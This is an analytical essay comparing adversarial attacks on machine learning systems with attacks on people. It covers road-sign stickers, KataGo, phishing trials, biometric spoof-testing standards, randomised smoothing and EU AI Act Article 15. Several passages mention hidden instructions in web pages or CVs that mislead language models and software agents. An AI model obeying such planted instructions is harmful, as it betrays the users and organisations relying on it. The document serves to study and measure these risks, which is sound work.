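Anyone who owns a copy of a machine can attack it as often as they like without being noticed, then use the successful attacks on every other copy. The attackers that beat KataGo depended on this kind of practice. Someone who wants to attack people has to practice on an imitation of them, but the imitation can be good. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a program against such an imitation, and it had about three-quarters as much effect on real people as on the imitation, measured from the 50% baseline. Eykholt's road-sign stickers lost a larger share of their effect when stickers made for one detector were tried on others. Attackers also can't practice privately on a language model that they can reach only through its maker's website, because the maker can watch.

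Attacks on people repeat less exactly than attacks on machines. A sticker that fools one car's sign reader should fool the same reader in other cars under the same conditions. Veerabadran and colleagues found some pictures that swayed separate groups of participants, and the sender of the vacation email could expect about three clicks from every ten employees, but couldn't know which three would click. That hardly matters to a thief who needs any one employee, since ten recipients would give a 97% chance of at least one click, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants a particular driver to miss a particular stop sign. The best attacks on machines produce a chosen error on nearly every attempt, and none of the experiments on people came close to that.

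Sending an extra email costs almost nothing, whether a person or a program reads it. Long deceptions used to cost more because somebody had to carry on each conversation. At the £30 an hour the debaters earned, a typical 14-minute conversation would cost £7 in wages. A language model removes that cost and argues better, so price is becoming a weaker reason to think people are safer than programs. Bribing an assessor still takes money and risks exposure.

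A person who gets a hundred strange requests in an afternoon will probably become suspicious, while a model that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of the earlier attempts, though other software may keep count. Over longer periods, suspicion may protect people only slightly. At UC San Diego Health, employees in the trained groups learned at once that they had fallen for a fake email, while those in the control group saw only an error page. The trained groups' click rates were only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. In the investment game, people became warier and invested less after a low repayment. The program repaid enough at the start to keep them investing, so their suspicion made the attack more expensive but did not stop it.

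### What a defender gains from a machine decider

A company can record everything a machine receives and does, then search the records for signs of attack. Few employers could or should record their staff so closely. Records of human choices may also help where they exist, as in an app or an online game. George and colleagues propose fitting a small network to each user's choices and looking for unusual shifts that suggest somebody is manipulating the rewards.

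After changing a model, a developer can also rerun every old attack and attribute any difference in the results to the change, apart from random variation in the model's answers. People can't be retested this way, because having seen a fake email once affects how they respond to it again, and a different email may be far easier or harder to spot. Ho and colleagues needed a control group and thousands of employees in each condition to detect an improvement of 1.7 points. An earlier trial with 14,000 employees, by Lain and colleagues, found no benefit from training.

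Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question several times in slightly different words, which people would find too annoying to tolerate, and combining the answers. This should help when a mistake depends on the exact wording. It would help less against an instruction hidden in a document, because the instruction could mislead the model each time it reads the document.

The greatest advantage of machines may be that one repair can reach every copy. New attacks may appear, as they did with the Go program KataGo, but developers can at least confirm that the old ones no longer work. Changing people's habits is slower and less certain. At UC San Diego Health, between 30% and 32% of employees in each of four trained groups fell for a simulated phishing email about vacation, as did 31% of untrained employees.

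## How often attackers act and what holds them back

Researchers and paid testers made most of the altered signs and planted instructions described so far. The harm these weaknesses cause in practice depends on whether anyone else has a reason to exploit them, and whether they have an easier way to get the same result.

### The knocked-down stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues raised the best-known objection to worrying about subtle stickers on stop signs. Someone who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction can knock the stop sign over, put a bag over it or cover it with a picture of another sign. Knocking the sign over is easier and more reliable than using a sticker, which takes expertise to design and may not work on the car's actual software, in different light or from another angle. Stop signs also go missing without an attacker, because the wind blows them down or nobody put one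 up. Carmakers therefore have to make cars that stay safe when a sign is missing, and such a car should also cope with a sticker that hides one. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that resistance to tiny alterations is worth more mistakes on ordinary signs.

People do take down road signs, and human drivers die as a result. One evening in September 1977, Kelly Hallett and a friend bent a stop sign over until it was parallel to the ground. The next morning Betty Jean Carley drove into the junction without stopping, and another car struck hers from the side and killed her. A trial judge convicted Hallett of negligent homicide. Hallett appealed, arguing that Carley had caused her own death by speeding. In *State v. Hallett* (1980), the Utah Supreme Court replied that she would presumably have obeyed the sign if it had been there, and that Hallett should have foreseen that removing it meant "setting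 a trap".

In Ohio in 2011, a teenager hid a stop sign with plastic wrap and petroleum jelly. An 81-year-old woman drove past it and into another vehicle, and she and her 85-year-old sister died. A judge sentenced the teenager to four years in prison, according to the Associated Press' *Ohio teen gets 4 years in stop-sign prank deaths* (2012). This hiding attack on a human driver required no knowledge of how people see.

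These attacks work on people as well as machines, and an attack that succeeds equally often against both cancels out of the break-even calculation. A car with an accurate map might even do better at such a junction than a driver who is new to the area. Stickers give little reason to hold a car to a stricter standard than a driver unless some attackers choose methods that fool only the machine over these cruder ones.

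### Reasons to prefer an attack that only machines notice

Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable change to an input gives an attacker better deniability and may work for longer before anyone detects it, though they found no convincing example of a real product where the change had to be undetectable. A driver who sees a fallen sign can report it, but nobody has a reason to report a sign that looks normal until a machine misreads it.

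Crude attacks can go unreported too. The National Registry of Exonerations describes a junction in Florida where three 18-year-olds died in February 1996 because the stop sign was lying at the side of the road. Several witnesses later said it had been down for days.

The same case shows how hard it can be to prove who took a sign down. In 1997, a jury convicted three young people of manslaughter, and a judge sentenced each of them to 15 years. They admitted stealing other signs but denied touching this one, and a witness had seen a lorry backing towards it the day before the crash. An appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions in 2001 because the prosecution had made improper comments to the jury, and prosecutors then dropped the charges. If it is this hard to identify who knocked down a sign, using a sticker instead gives an attacker less of an advantage than it first seems.

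The advantage is larger for attacks on software. Schneier points out in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* that a hacker could get into a sign reader and swap the labels for "stop" and "45 mph", which would be far easier than designing stickers. But the hacker has to break into a computer, while someone who feeds the model a misleading input is only using it as its makers intended. Schneier considers the misleading input much safer for the attacker. He also thinks attacks on models could reach more targets than hacking, which targets one computer at a time.

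An attacker may also want to harm only one company's machines. Knocking down a stop sign endangers whoever arrives next, so a protester who objects to driverless taxis might refuse to do that but be willing to put up a pattern that only the taxis misread. A blackmailer who threatens to embarrass one fleet might make the same choice. Human drivers don't face these attackers, so such attacks would raise the attack share only for machines.

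The possibility of reusing an attack is a weaker reason to demand higher reliability than it looks, at least for road signs. A sticker designed to fool one car may work on every car with the same sign reader, but somebody still has to visit each junction. If designing the sticker takes 200 hours, and applying it takes ten minutes, the same as bending the sign over, then the attacker never recovers the 200 hours, however many signs they alter. Reuse helps attackers more when reaching each additional target takes almost no effort, as with an instruction on a web page that a million software agents read.

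### Motives and penalties

The earlier condition for a profitable attack, that s·g exceeds k, leaves out punishment. If the attacker expects to be caught with probability q, and the punishment is as bad as losing an amount F, the attack pays only when

s·g > k + q·F

In the earlier example, an attack that costs $20 and has a 50% chance of bringing in $100 makes an average profit of $30. If the attacker has a 1% chance of getting caught, a punishment equivalent to losing $3,000 cancels this profit. Someone who can attack anonymously from another country has almost no chance of getting caught, so even a severe penalty does little to deter them.

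People who damage road signs don't always make this kind of calculation. Stealing a sign is usually a misdemeanour for a first offence in the United States, but it becomes a felony in states including California, Oklahoma and South Carolina if somebody is hurt or killed, according to CriminalDefenseLawyer's *Is Stealing a Road Sign a Felony?*. The heavier penalty can deter only people who think of the crash beforehand. The judge in the Ohio case called the teenager's actions "childish and juvenile" and suspended the rest of his sentence after eight months, according to WOUB's *Sentenced Shortened For Deadly Stop Sign Prankster*. Hallett's offence, negligent homicide, covers people who fail to notice a risk they should have noticed.

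Motives differ so much between settings that an attack share from one says little about another.

| Setting | Usual motive | What discourages attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Road signs and driverless cars | Mischief, protest or a grudge | Little to gain, and danger to bystanders |
| Payments, loans and identity checks | Money | Cost, and the chance that investigators trace the money |
| Hiring, admissions and benefits | A job, a place or a payment | Effort, and rejection if the assessor notices, though much gaming is legal |
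| Software agents with access to private files | Money or secrets | Monitoring, and easier routes such as phishing an employee |

In Colombia's census, where a low score got people health insurance, somebody changed the answers of at least 12% of the people on the register. Hardly anyone gains from a misread stop sign, so the share of signs attacked is probably far lower, although each successful attack could kill someone.

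Raff and colleagues think that governments, banks and companies whose models end up inside many other products are most at risk. A hostile state has the resources to try many methods at once. It doesn't need to profit from each attack, and foreign police can't easily arrest its staff, so neither side of the inequality above restrains it much. A spy who wants to keep reading a ministry's files has to stay unnoticed, so a subtle attack on the ministry's software agent is more attractive to the spy than to a thief who needs only one payment.

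Other attackers have easier options. Raff and colleagues note that criminals who target hospitals mostly use ransomware, because deceiving a hospital's fraud detector would take more work for less money. Someone who wanted to give a patient a false diagnosis could edit the medical record instead of altering the scan. Malware writers can buy simple tools that disguise a program from virus scanners. At a checkpoint with both a face-recognition camera and a guard, Gilmer and colleagues expect an impostor to choose a good disguise that fools both, rather than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

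### Interference with driverless taxis

People have interfered with driverless taxis in crude ways that work because the cars are cautious. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of taxis run by Cruise and Waymo, and the cars stood still until somebody removed the cones. People have also stood in front of the cars to stop them moving. In 2025, about 50 people summoned Waymo taxis to the same dead-end street in San Francisco as a prank.

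These people chose methods that needed no knowledge of machine learning, as Gilmer and colleagues would predict. But unlike the fallen stop sign, the cone doesn't work on human drivers, who would get out and take it off. Some crude attacks work only against machines, so the example of the knocked-down sign doesn't settle whether machines face more attacks than people do.

Adam Millard-Ball's *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) uses game theory to analyse how pedestrians might exploit the caution of automated cars. A pedestrian who wants to cross and an approaching driver are playing a game of chicken, in which each does best if the other gives way. Pedestrians usually wait because a human driver may be distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If they know that a car will always stop, they can cross whenever they like, which may make automated cars slow and unattractive in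 busy parts of cities.

A pedestrian who values the time saved at 10 cents and counts being hit as a $1 million loss steps out only if the chance of being hit is below one in 10 million. The pedestrian therefore waits if one human driver in 100,000 would fail to stop, but crosses in front of an automated car that fails only once in 100 million times. The car is easier to exploit because it is more reliable, so a stricter limit on its errors would make the problem worse.

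A driverless taxi that stops for a pedestrian is making the right decision, however, so blocking one is not an attack in the sense of causing a wrong decision. The harm is mostly delay, though a stopped taxi can also block an ambulance or leave a passenger vulnerable to whoever is standing in front of it.

### Recorded attacks on deployed systems

Lists of "real-world" attacks on machine learning include many that researchers carried out. Raff and colleagues examined eight cases, most from a collection kept by MITRE, a US research organisation, and the rest from well-known papers that describe their attacks as practical.

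| Kind of case | Examples |
|---|---|
| Experiments by researchers | Copying a translation program by sending it sentences; a printed patch on a hat that interferes with face recognition; a sound that makes a voice check accept the wrong speaker |
| Weaknesses that outsiders reported | Text that made Cylance's virus scanner accept malicious files; a way past Proofpoint's spam filter; a face-recognition service that left its code and training data open to anyone |
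| Events outside research | A $77 million invoice fraud against a Chinese government tax system; Google's evidence that Microsoft's Bing was copying its search results |

Only the tax fraud is a clear case of criminals fooling a deployed model for money. The system used face recognition to approve invoices. The criminals stole photographs of other people, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live ones, and sent invoices under the stolen identities. Raff and colleagues think that fingerprints, or better still registration in person, would have prevented much of the loss. In the dispute between Google and Microsoft, Microsoft denied copying Google's results in the way Google described, and neither company needed machine learning for its part.

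Raff and colleagues recorded one fraud among eight cases, but they left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, so their count doesn't show that attacks are rare. They excluded, for instance, the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. That is reasonable in a review of mathematical attacks, but anyone estimating the attack share has to count every deliberately misleading input, whether a person or a machine designed it. Gilmer and colleagues describe several kinds that were already common. Spammers put their text inside images to get past filters. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen so that copyright software won't recognise it, and their viewers accept the lower quality.

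The same pattern appears in computer security. Most laboratory attacks use gradients, which measure how each tiny change to an input affects a model's output. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with people in industry, believe real attackers don't compute gradients and could not identify one who did.

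Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cited this finding about programs that look for intruders on a network. Outsiders cannot see inside such a program, usually cannot query it, and can't change one feature of their traffic without affecting others. The paper therefore considers the most practical attacks to be simple changes made without knowledge of the model. It proposes a defence that adds almost no overhead, which looks better the less often attackers use gradients.

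Incident lists probably undercount attacks of every kind. An attack is listed only if the victim notices a wrong decision, realises that somebody caused it and tells others. If a quarter of attacks pass each step, the list contains one attack in 64. Subtle attacks are more likely to drop out at the first two steps, so the list will also make attackers look cruder than they are. Even when a company discovers traffic that got past its detector, it may not be able to tell from the traffic whether the sender calculated the changes or guessed them.

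Records can also overcount attacks. Until 2001, the Florida crash counted as a sign theft that killed three people, although the lorry may have knocked the sign over by accident.

### Whether a quiet record is reassuring

Software engineers often take a drop in fault reports as a sign that a program is ready for use. Users find the most obvious faults soon after release, developers fix them, and reports become less frequent. Companies also reuse old code partly because years without trouble seem to show that it is sound.

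Clark and colleagues found that this reasoning is unreliable for flaws that attackers can exploit. Most releases had a honeymoon, in which the wait for the first flaw was longer than the wait between the first and the second, so the quietest period came before anyone had fixed a flaw. The effect was stronger in major releases, where the median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.8, compared with 1.54 overall. Honeymoons lasted from one day to more than three years, so no fixed trial period can show that attackers have finished learning.

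The pattern was less consistent than Clark and colleagues suggest. In 2002, 71% of releases had a honeymoon, but in 2001, 2003 and 2004 the share was between 49% and 53%, about what chance alone would produce.

Being able to read a program's code does not seem to be enough to overcome the unfamiliarity that Clark and colleagues blame for the delay. The first flaw took a median of 115 days to find in open-source releases, whose code anyone can read, and 98 days in closed-source ones. Other differences between the programs, such as how many people used them, could also explain this gap. Still, the result gives a carmaker little reason to expect that keeping its sign reader's code secret will delay the first attack.

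Old code was not especially safe either. Clark and colleagues cite a study by Ozment of the OpenBSD operating system. After seven and a half years and 15 releases, 61% of the original code was still present, and it accounted for 62% of the flaws found.

Automated search could shorten the quiet period by learning faster what used to take people months. If one input in 100,000 triggers a weakness, a person who tries 20 inputs a day needs almost 14 years on average to find it, while a program that tries 20,000 a day needs five days. Something similar happened with the Go program KataGo. Nobody was known to have exploited its weakness until researchers trained another program to look for one.

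The time saved depends on how quickly the attacker can test each input. Anyone can play millions of games against a private copy of KataGo, but testing whether a car can read a sign requires driving the car past it. An attacker can search faster on a public detector, but most stickers designed this way failed in the rooftop tests on real cars.

Raff and colleagues expect attackers to turn to models eventually if companies improve only their ordinary security, because fooling the model will then be the easiest way in. Schneier expects models to improve, leaving the software around them as the weakest part in the long run. He compares machine learning to cryptography, where researchers broke one method after another in the 1990s until the methods became strong enough that attackers mostly went around them. In both forecasts, attackers take the easiest route, but the forecasts differ over whether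 companies will secure their models or their other software faster.

Makers can run the same automated searches before release, when nobody outside has a copy to practise on. They can then repair any weakness they find before it harms anyone, if a repair exists. After release, an attacker needs only one weakness that the maker's search missed, and may have years to find it.

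## Measuring a system's errors under attack

A maker who searches for weaknesses before release also needs to report the results in a form that buyers can read alongside the average error rate. The best-developed example comes from biometric systems, which recognise people by physical features such as faces and fingerprints.

### Strangers and impostors

A biometric system can make two kinds of mistake in ordinary use. Its false reject rate is the share of the rightful user's attempts that it rejects. Its false accept rate, often called the false match rate, is the share of strangers' attempts that it accepts as that user's. Testers measure this second rate with strangers who present their own faces or fingers and don't try to impersonate the user.

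The Android Developers Blog (2018) explained that neither rate accounts for an active attacker. Google therefore added a spoof acceptance rate, which measures how often a phone accepts an imitation of its owner, such as a photograph, a voice recording or a fake fingerprint. This is the attack success rate, s, for such attacks.

The international standard for such tests is ISO/IEC 30107-3, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023). A presentation attack is an attempt to mislead the system by showing something to its camera or sensor. Testers calculate a separate rate for each kind of fake, such as fingerprints made from one recipe, so they can identify the most successful kind available to an attacker with given skill and resources.

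The standard defines the rates, and other organisations set the pass marks. Android's *Measure biometric unlock security* sorts phones into three classes that differ only in their limits on spoofs. For ordinary mistakes, all three allow at most one stranger in 50,000 to be accepted and at most 10% of the owner's attempts to be rejected.

| Android class | All kinds of fake together | Simpler kinds (Level A) | Harder kinds (Level B) | Any single kind |
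|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 (strongest) | 7% | 7% | 20% | 40% |
| Class 2 | 20% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Class 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

The class determines what the phone may do. Owners of a Class 3 phone can go up to 72 hours without entering a PIN, and apps can use its face or fingerprint check to protect their secret keys. In Class 2, the limit is 24 hours and apps cannot use the check to protect their keys. In Class 1, apps cannot use the check at all.

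The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes alternatives to passwords, certifies biometric products. The next table gives the limits in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025).

| FIDO certificate | False accepts in the laboratory | Any single kind of fake | All kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLevel 1 | 1 in 100 | 15% | No limit |
| BioLevel 1+ | 1 in 10,000 | 15% | No limit |
| BioLevel 2 | 1 in 100 | 7% | No limit |
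| BioLevel 2+ | 1 in 10,000 | 7% | No limit |
| Face verification, Level 1 | 1 in 100 | 7% | 4% |
| Face verification, Level 2 | 1 in 3,000 | 7% | 4% |

The false accept limits for the BioLevels come from FIDO's summary table, but another passage in the same document assigns the 1 in 10,000 limit to Levels 2 and 2+ instead. At the levels with a laboratory limit of 1 in 100, makers must also submit their own evidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. By the table's figures, a Level 1+ product has passed a harder laboratory test against strangers than a Level 2 product, but an easier one against impostors.

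Some specialists consider these limits too generous. Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reported criticism that the spoof acceptance rate for phones in Android's top class should be closer to 1% than 7%.

### A phone that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a phone's face unlock accepts one stranger in 100,000 and rejects its owner 3% of the time, both well within Android's limits. Testers then register ten people and show the phone a printed photograph of each person ten times. The phone unlocks in 60 of the 100 attempts, which is above the 40% limit for a single kind of fake, so it fails all three of Android's biometric classes.

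A thief who tries his own face has a one in 100,000 chance of unlocking this phone. With a photograph of the owner, his chance is 60%, which is 60,000 times as high. The maker could halve the false accept rate by requiring a closer match, but a good photograph might still pass. A depth sensor would be more useful, because it can distinguish a flat picture from a head.

Real products can also rank differently on the two tests. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Certified Products* lists a face-verification product from iProov that accepted 0.021% of strangers and no spoofs, and one from Candour that accepted no strangers and 1.76% of spoofs. Different laboratories tested the two products, so small differences between their rates mean little.

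A system that rejected everybody would have a spoof acceptance rate of zero. ISO/IEC therefore define a combined rate, which adds the false reject rate to the spoof acceptance rate. From the listed figures, the combined rate is 0.14% for iProov and 6.16% for Candour. Candour's is higher mainly because its product rejected 4.40% of rightful users.

### How to run a test under attack

Testers first define the threat model. FIDO's laboratories attack only the camera or sensor, using methods that require little expertise. They do not carry out injection attacks, in which a criminal bypasses the camera and feeds a false video into the software. For face verification, the maker must submit a written description of its protection against injection, which the laboratory checks without attacking the product. A bank therefore cannot infer from a product's 0% spoof acceptance rate how well the product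 resists injected deepfakes.

The testers then choose the kinds of attack. A FIDO laboratory picks six simpler kinds of fake and eight harder ones, and designs four of the harder ones for the product's technology. It has to make one fake of each kind for each of 15 people, or 210 in total. It also has to check that the fakes are good copies, because a product that rejects a bad copy might still accept a good one. Android discards results from any kind of fake that could not fool a system with its spoof detection switched off. Wang and colleagues similarly tried their rebuilt road-sign stickers on the original detectors before testing cars with them.

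Testers should also be able to adapt to the defence. Android's testers first vary the conditions to find those in which each kind of fake works best, then measure the spoof acceptance rate only under those conditions. FIDO's procedure, by contrast, requires the laboratory to give the maker its recipes and materials well before the test, so the maker can prepare for attacks that a criminal would not announce. The four kinds of fake designed for the product partly make up for this.

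Letting attackers adapt to a system's defences can completely change the result of a test, as it did when researchers retrained their attackers against the repaired Go program KataGo. A score against a fixed list of old attacks is a weak substitute for such a test. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Meyers (2025) compared attacks and defences and concluded that common measures of robustness are poor indicators of how systems perform under real attack.

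The number of attempts also has to suit how people will use the product. FIDO's testers present each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts for each kind of fake and 2,100 in all. To meet the 7% limit, a product may accept at most ten of the 150. A face-verification product in service must stop an applicant after five attempts, but laboratories normally switch this limit off. If all attempts are independent, an impostor facing a product that accepted ten of 150 has a 29% chance of passing within five tries. But if all ten successes came from one person's fake, which worked every time, an impostor posing as a randomly chosen victim has only about a 7% chance.

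Laboratories also have to agree on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a fingerprint reader does not respond to a fake in 50 of 150 attempts, rejects it in 90 and accepts it in 10. FIDO counts the 50 as failed attacks, so the attack success rate is 6.7%. Android leaves out attempts in which the phone could not collect enough data, which raises the rate to 10%. The reader would therefore meet a 7% limit under FIDO's rule but not under Android's.

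Even with agreed rules, chance affects which products pass. Android recommends a test large enough for a margin of error of five percentage points, so a phone with a measured rate of 7% may have a true rate from 2% to 12%. Under FIDO's rules, a product that really accepts 10% of one kind of fake has about an 11% chance of staying within the limit of ten in 150, if attempts are independent. Showing that the rate is below 1%, as Android's critics would like, takes about 300 independent attempts with no successes.

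### The worst kind and the mean

ISO/IEC give an example of two systems that face ten kinds of fake, each presented 100 times. The first detects every fake of nine kinds but none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of each kind. The first has the higher average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can defeat it every time.

Which system is safer depends on how often attackers use the tenth kind. If they use it in a fraction q of attacks, they beat the first system with probability q and the second with probability 15%, so the first is safer only while q is below 15%. q might stay below 15% if the tenth kind were very hard to carry out or a guard could spot it, but probably not once somebody had published instructions for it.

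A limit on the mean alone would allow a serious weakness to one kind of attack. Android's 40% limit for any single kind only partly fixes this. Suppose testers try 14 kinds equally often, and a Class 3 phone accepts one of the harder kinds 40% of the time. The phone can still meet the 7% overall limit if it accepts the other 13 kinds no more than about 4.5% of the time on average. Five independent attempts with that harder kind would then unlock it 92% of the time. Android strongly recommends, but does not require, that Class 3 phones accept no kind more than 7% of the time.

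FIDO's face-verification rules are stricter on this point. A product fails if it accepts 11 of 150 masks of one kind, even if it rejects every other fake and so has a mean acceptance rate of only 0.5%. A product that accepts ten fakes of every kind also fails, because its total of 140 exceeds the 84 allowed by the 4% overall limit.

Both figures are worth reporting for other machines, such as the sign readers in the rooftop tests. Most stickers failed in those tests, but two versions worked every time on one car.

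### What a failed search leaves open

Testing strangers takes comparatively few resources. With 245 people, a laboratory can compare all 29,890 possible pairs by computer. If no pair matches, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the false accept rate is at most about one in 10,000. A different group of people should give much the same result.

A test with fakes can show a system's error rate only for the kinds of fake tested. If a product rejects all 150 fakes of one kind, and the attempts are independent, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true acceptance rate for that kind is below 2%. If the fakes represent only 15 people, and each person's fakes either always work or never do, the test amounts to 15 observations, and the limit rises to 18%. ISO/IEC note that differences in material, thickness, moisture and other properties could define tens of thousands of kinds of fake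 fingerprint, and that error rates for one set cannot be assumed to hold for another. Android acknowledges that its face tests mainly use copies of the owner's face and that future researchers may find other successful attacks.

A search for attacks can only set an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better search might find more errors. If the best search makes a sign reader misread 25 of 100 pictures, the system's robust accuracy on them is at most 75%. A certified guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that no change of a stated kind can alter the system's answer, sets a lower limit. If the maker can certify correct answers for 60 of the pictures, robust accuracy is between 60% and 75%.

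### The randomised-smoothing guarantee

One way to obtain such a guarantee is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, lets a network read them all and gives the most common answer. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the network gives that answer on a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change to the picture smaller than

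R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the system's answer. As in the earlier formula for the distance to the nearest error, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in the picture.

The proof relies on the overlap between the clouds of noisy copies around the original and altered pictures. Changing the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud by d. The share of copies that get the original answer falls fastest when a flat boundary separates them from the rest and the attacker moves the picture straight towards it. In that worst case, the share is Φ((R − d)/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R.

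Suppose a picture's pixel values range from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright), σ is 0.5, and the network classifies 9,940 of 10,000 noisy copies as a stop sign. The maker can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99%. The guaranteed distance is then 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

In a colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a change of 1.16 spread evenly alters each colour value by about three-quarters of one step on a 256-step scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker that covers 5% of the picture and changes each colour value there by 0.5 is a change of about 43, or 37 times the guaranteed distance. The maker would need noise with a standard deviation of about 19, on a scale from 0 to 1, to extend the guarantee to that sticker with p still at 99%, and that much noise would make the picture unreadable.

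The guarantee is therefore of little use on a road, where attackers use stickers, bags and posters. Other methods can certify a system against any patch up to a stated size, but not against a larger patch or a fallen sign. A guarantee also doesn't show that the answer is right. If the network classifies 99% of the noisy copies of a poster as a stop sign, the false stop sign gets the same guarantee as a real one. The proof covers only the network that classifies the picture, not the tracker, the map or the brakes. With 10,000 copies per picture and 10 to 30 pictures a second, the car would have to run the network 100,000 to 300,000 times a second.

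### Covert tests of people

Employers and governments sometimes measure people's errors under attack in much the same way, as with the simulated phishing emails at UC San Diego Health and covert tests at airports. Almost no passengers carry bombs, and screeners may never learn about a weapon they missed, so a checkpoint's ordinary record is a poor guide to how often an attacker would get through.

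In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, a failure rate of 96% for the screeners. One investigator set off an alarm, but the screener who searched him missed the fake explosive taped to his back. In 2017, ABC News put the failure rate in a new round of tests at around 80%, citing an unnamed source.

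If the 70 tests were independent, the true success rate for such investigators was probably between 88% and 99%. The government kept the details secret, so outsiders can't break down the results by type of attack or tell whether the 2017 tests were equally hard. The investigators may also have known more about the procedures than most attackers would. Since a checkpoint combines scanners with people, the scanners may have caused some of the failures.

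The results still show that human judgement does not guarantee a low attack success rate. If attacks on the human in the break-even example succeeded 96% of the time, the machine would have the lower overall error rate at any attack share. A real comparison would have to use the same investigators to test both the human and the machine, with the same objects and the same time to prepare.

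## What AI law and vehicle rules demand

Android does not give a phone its top security rating if fakes unlock it in more than 7% of attempts. The EU's AI Act and the United Nations' vehicle regulations set no comparable limit for a hiring program or a car's sign reader. These rules require makers to work out how people could attack their products, take suitable measures and document the results. When vehicle regulators compare machines with human drivers, they mostly compare overall safety, which can hide a serious weakness to rare attacks.

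### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including programs that assess job applicants, university applicants or borrowers. Article 15 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and has separate wording for ordinary errors, accidents and attacks. The table quotes the text from the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

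| Property | Central wording | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "an appropriate level" | Ordinary errors |
| Robustness | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | Accidents and unexpected conditions |
| Cybersecurity | "resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" | Deliberate attacks |

The paragraph on cybersecurity lists attacks that the provider's technical measures must address "where appropriate". They include data poisoning, which *BadNets* used to plant its flaw, and adversarial examples, defined as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". This definition doesn't require a change to the input to be small or hard for people to notice, so it seems broad enough to cover a hidden instruction in a CV.

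Whether Article 15 covers gaming is less clear, because it refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit "system vulnerabilities". An applicant may submit a CV but has no permission to give the recruiter's software instructions, so hidden text probably qualifies. An applicant who pays for coaching before a test uses the system as the employer intended, so a court might find that no vulnerability was exploited. If coaching makes the program's decisions less accurate, the provider still has to keep accuracy at an appropriate level.

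Lawyers and computer scientists do not always use "robustness" in the same way. Machine learning researchers call resistance to adversarial examples a kind of robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, place such resistance under cybersecurity, because Article 15 limits robustness to problems with unintended causes. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) discusses the same article but uses "robustness" for resistance to deliberate interference.

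The label matters because a system must be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty concerning attacks is slightly weaker, perhaps because providers have less control over attackers than over faults in their own systems. If they are right, EU law does the opposite of what the argument from exploitability recommends. But their inference rests on three words, and courts have not tested it because the duty does not apply yet.

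Providers of hiring programs and similar systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### What "appropriate" means

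Article 15 doesn't define an appropriate level, so Nolte and colleagues infer its meaning from neighbouring articles. A provider must consider the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, and balance the Act's requirements against each other. The remaining risks to health, safety and fundamental rights must be acceptable, and the provider must keep the assessment up to date. The Act does not require complete protection, since nobody can anticipate every attack and attackers adapt to each defence.

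Comparison with the state of the art can help or hurt a provider. If every available language model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, a provider is hardly at fault just because its model does too. But a model that resists attacks unusually well when it goes on sale may compare poorly a year later, because attack success rates have fallen quickly. The remaining risk must also be acceptable in itself. If hidden text got unqualified applicants past a hiring program one time in five, and no safeguard could lower that rate, the provider might have to withdraw the program even if its competitors did no better.

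Providers can choose how they measure accuracy, and the choice affects how well a system appears to withstand attack. Suppose a fraud detector correctly judges 1,000 payments, ten of which are fraudulent. If fraudsters then find a way to get nine of the ten past it, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.1%, but the share of frauds it catches falls from 100% to 10%. Nolte and colleagues want the Commission and the standards bodies to explain how providers should choose a metric.

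Buyers may also learn more about ordinary errors than about attacks. Article 15 requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires them to describe the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested, but neither article prescribes a metric for these, such as an attack success rate.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. They are voluntary, but the law presumes that a provider who follows them complies with the Act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to finish the standards by 30 April 2025, but they were still working on them in November 2025. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) found that the Act's robustness provisions were not specific enough and that it was uncertain how detailed the future standards would be.

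A year later, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) still asked providers, in a compliance checklist, what numerical threshold corresponds to an appropriate level of robustness. Other guidance uses yes-or-no questions. For instance, Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* asks whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if half the attacks in the tests succeeded, though a regulator who read the report might object.

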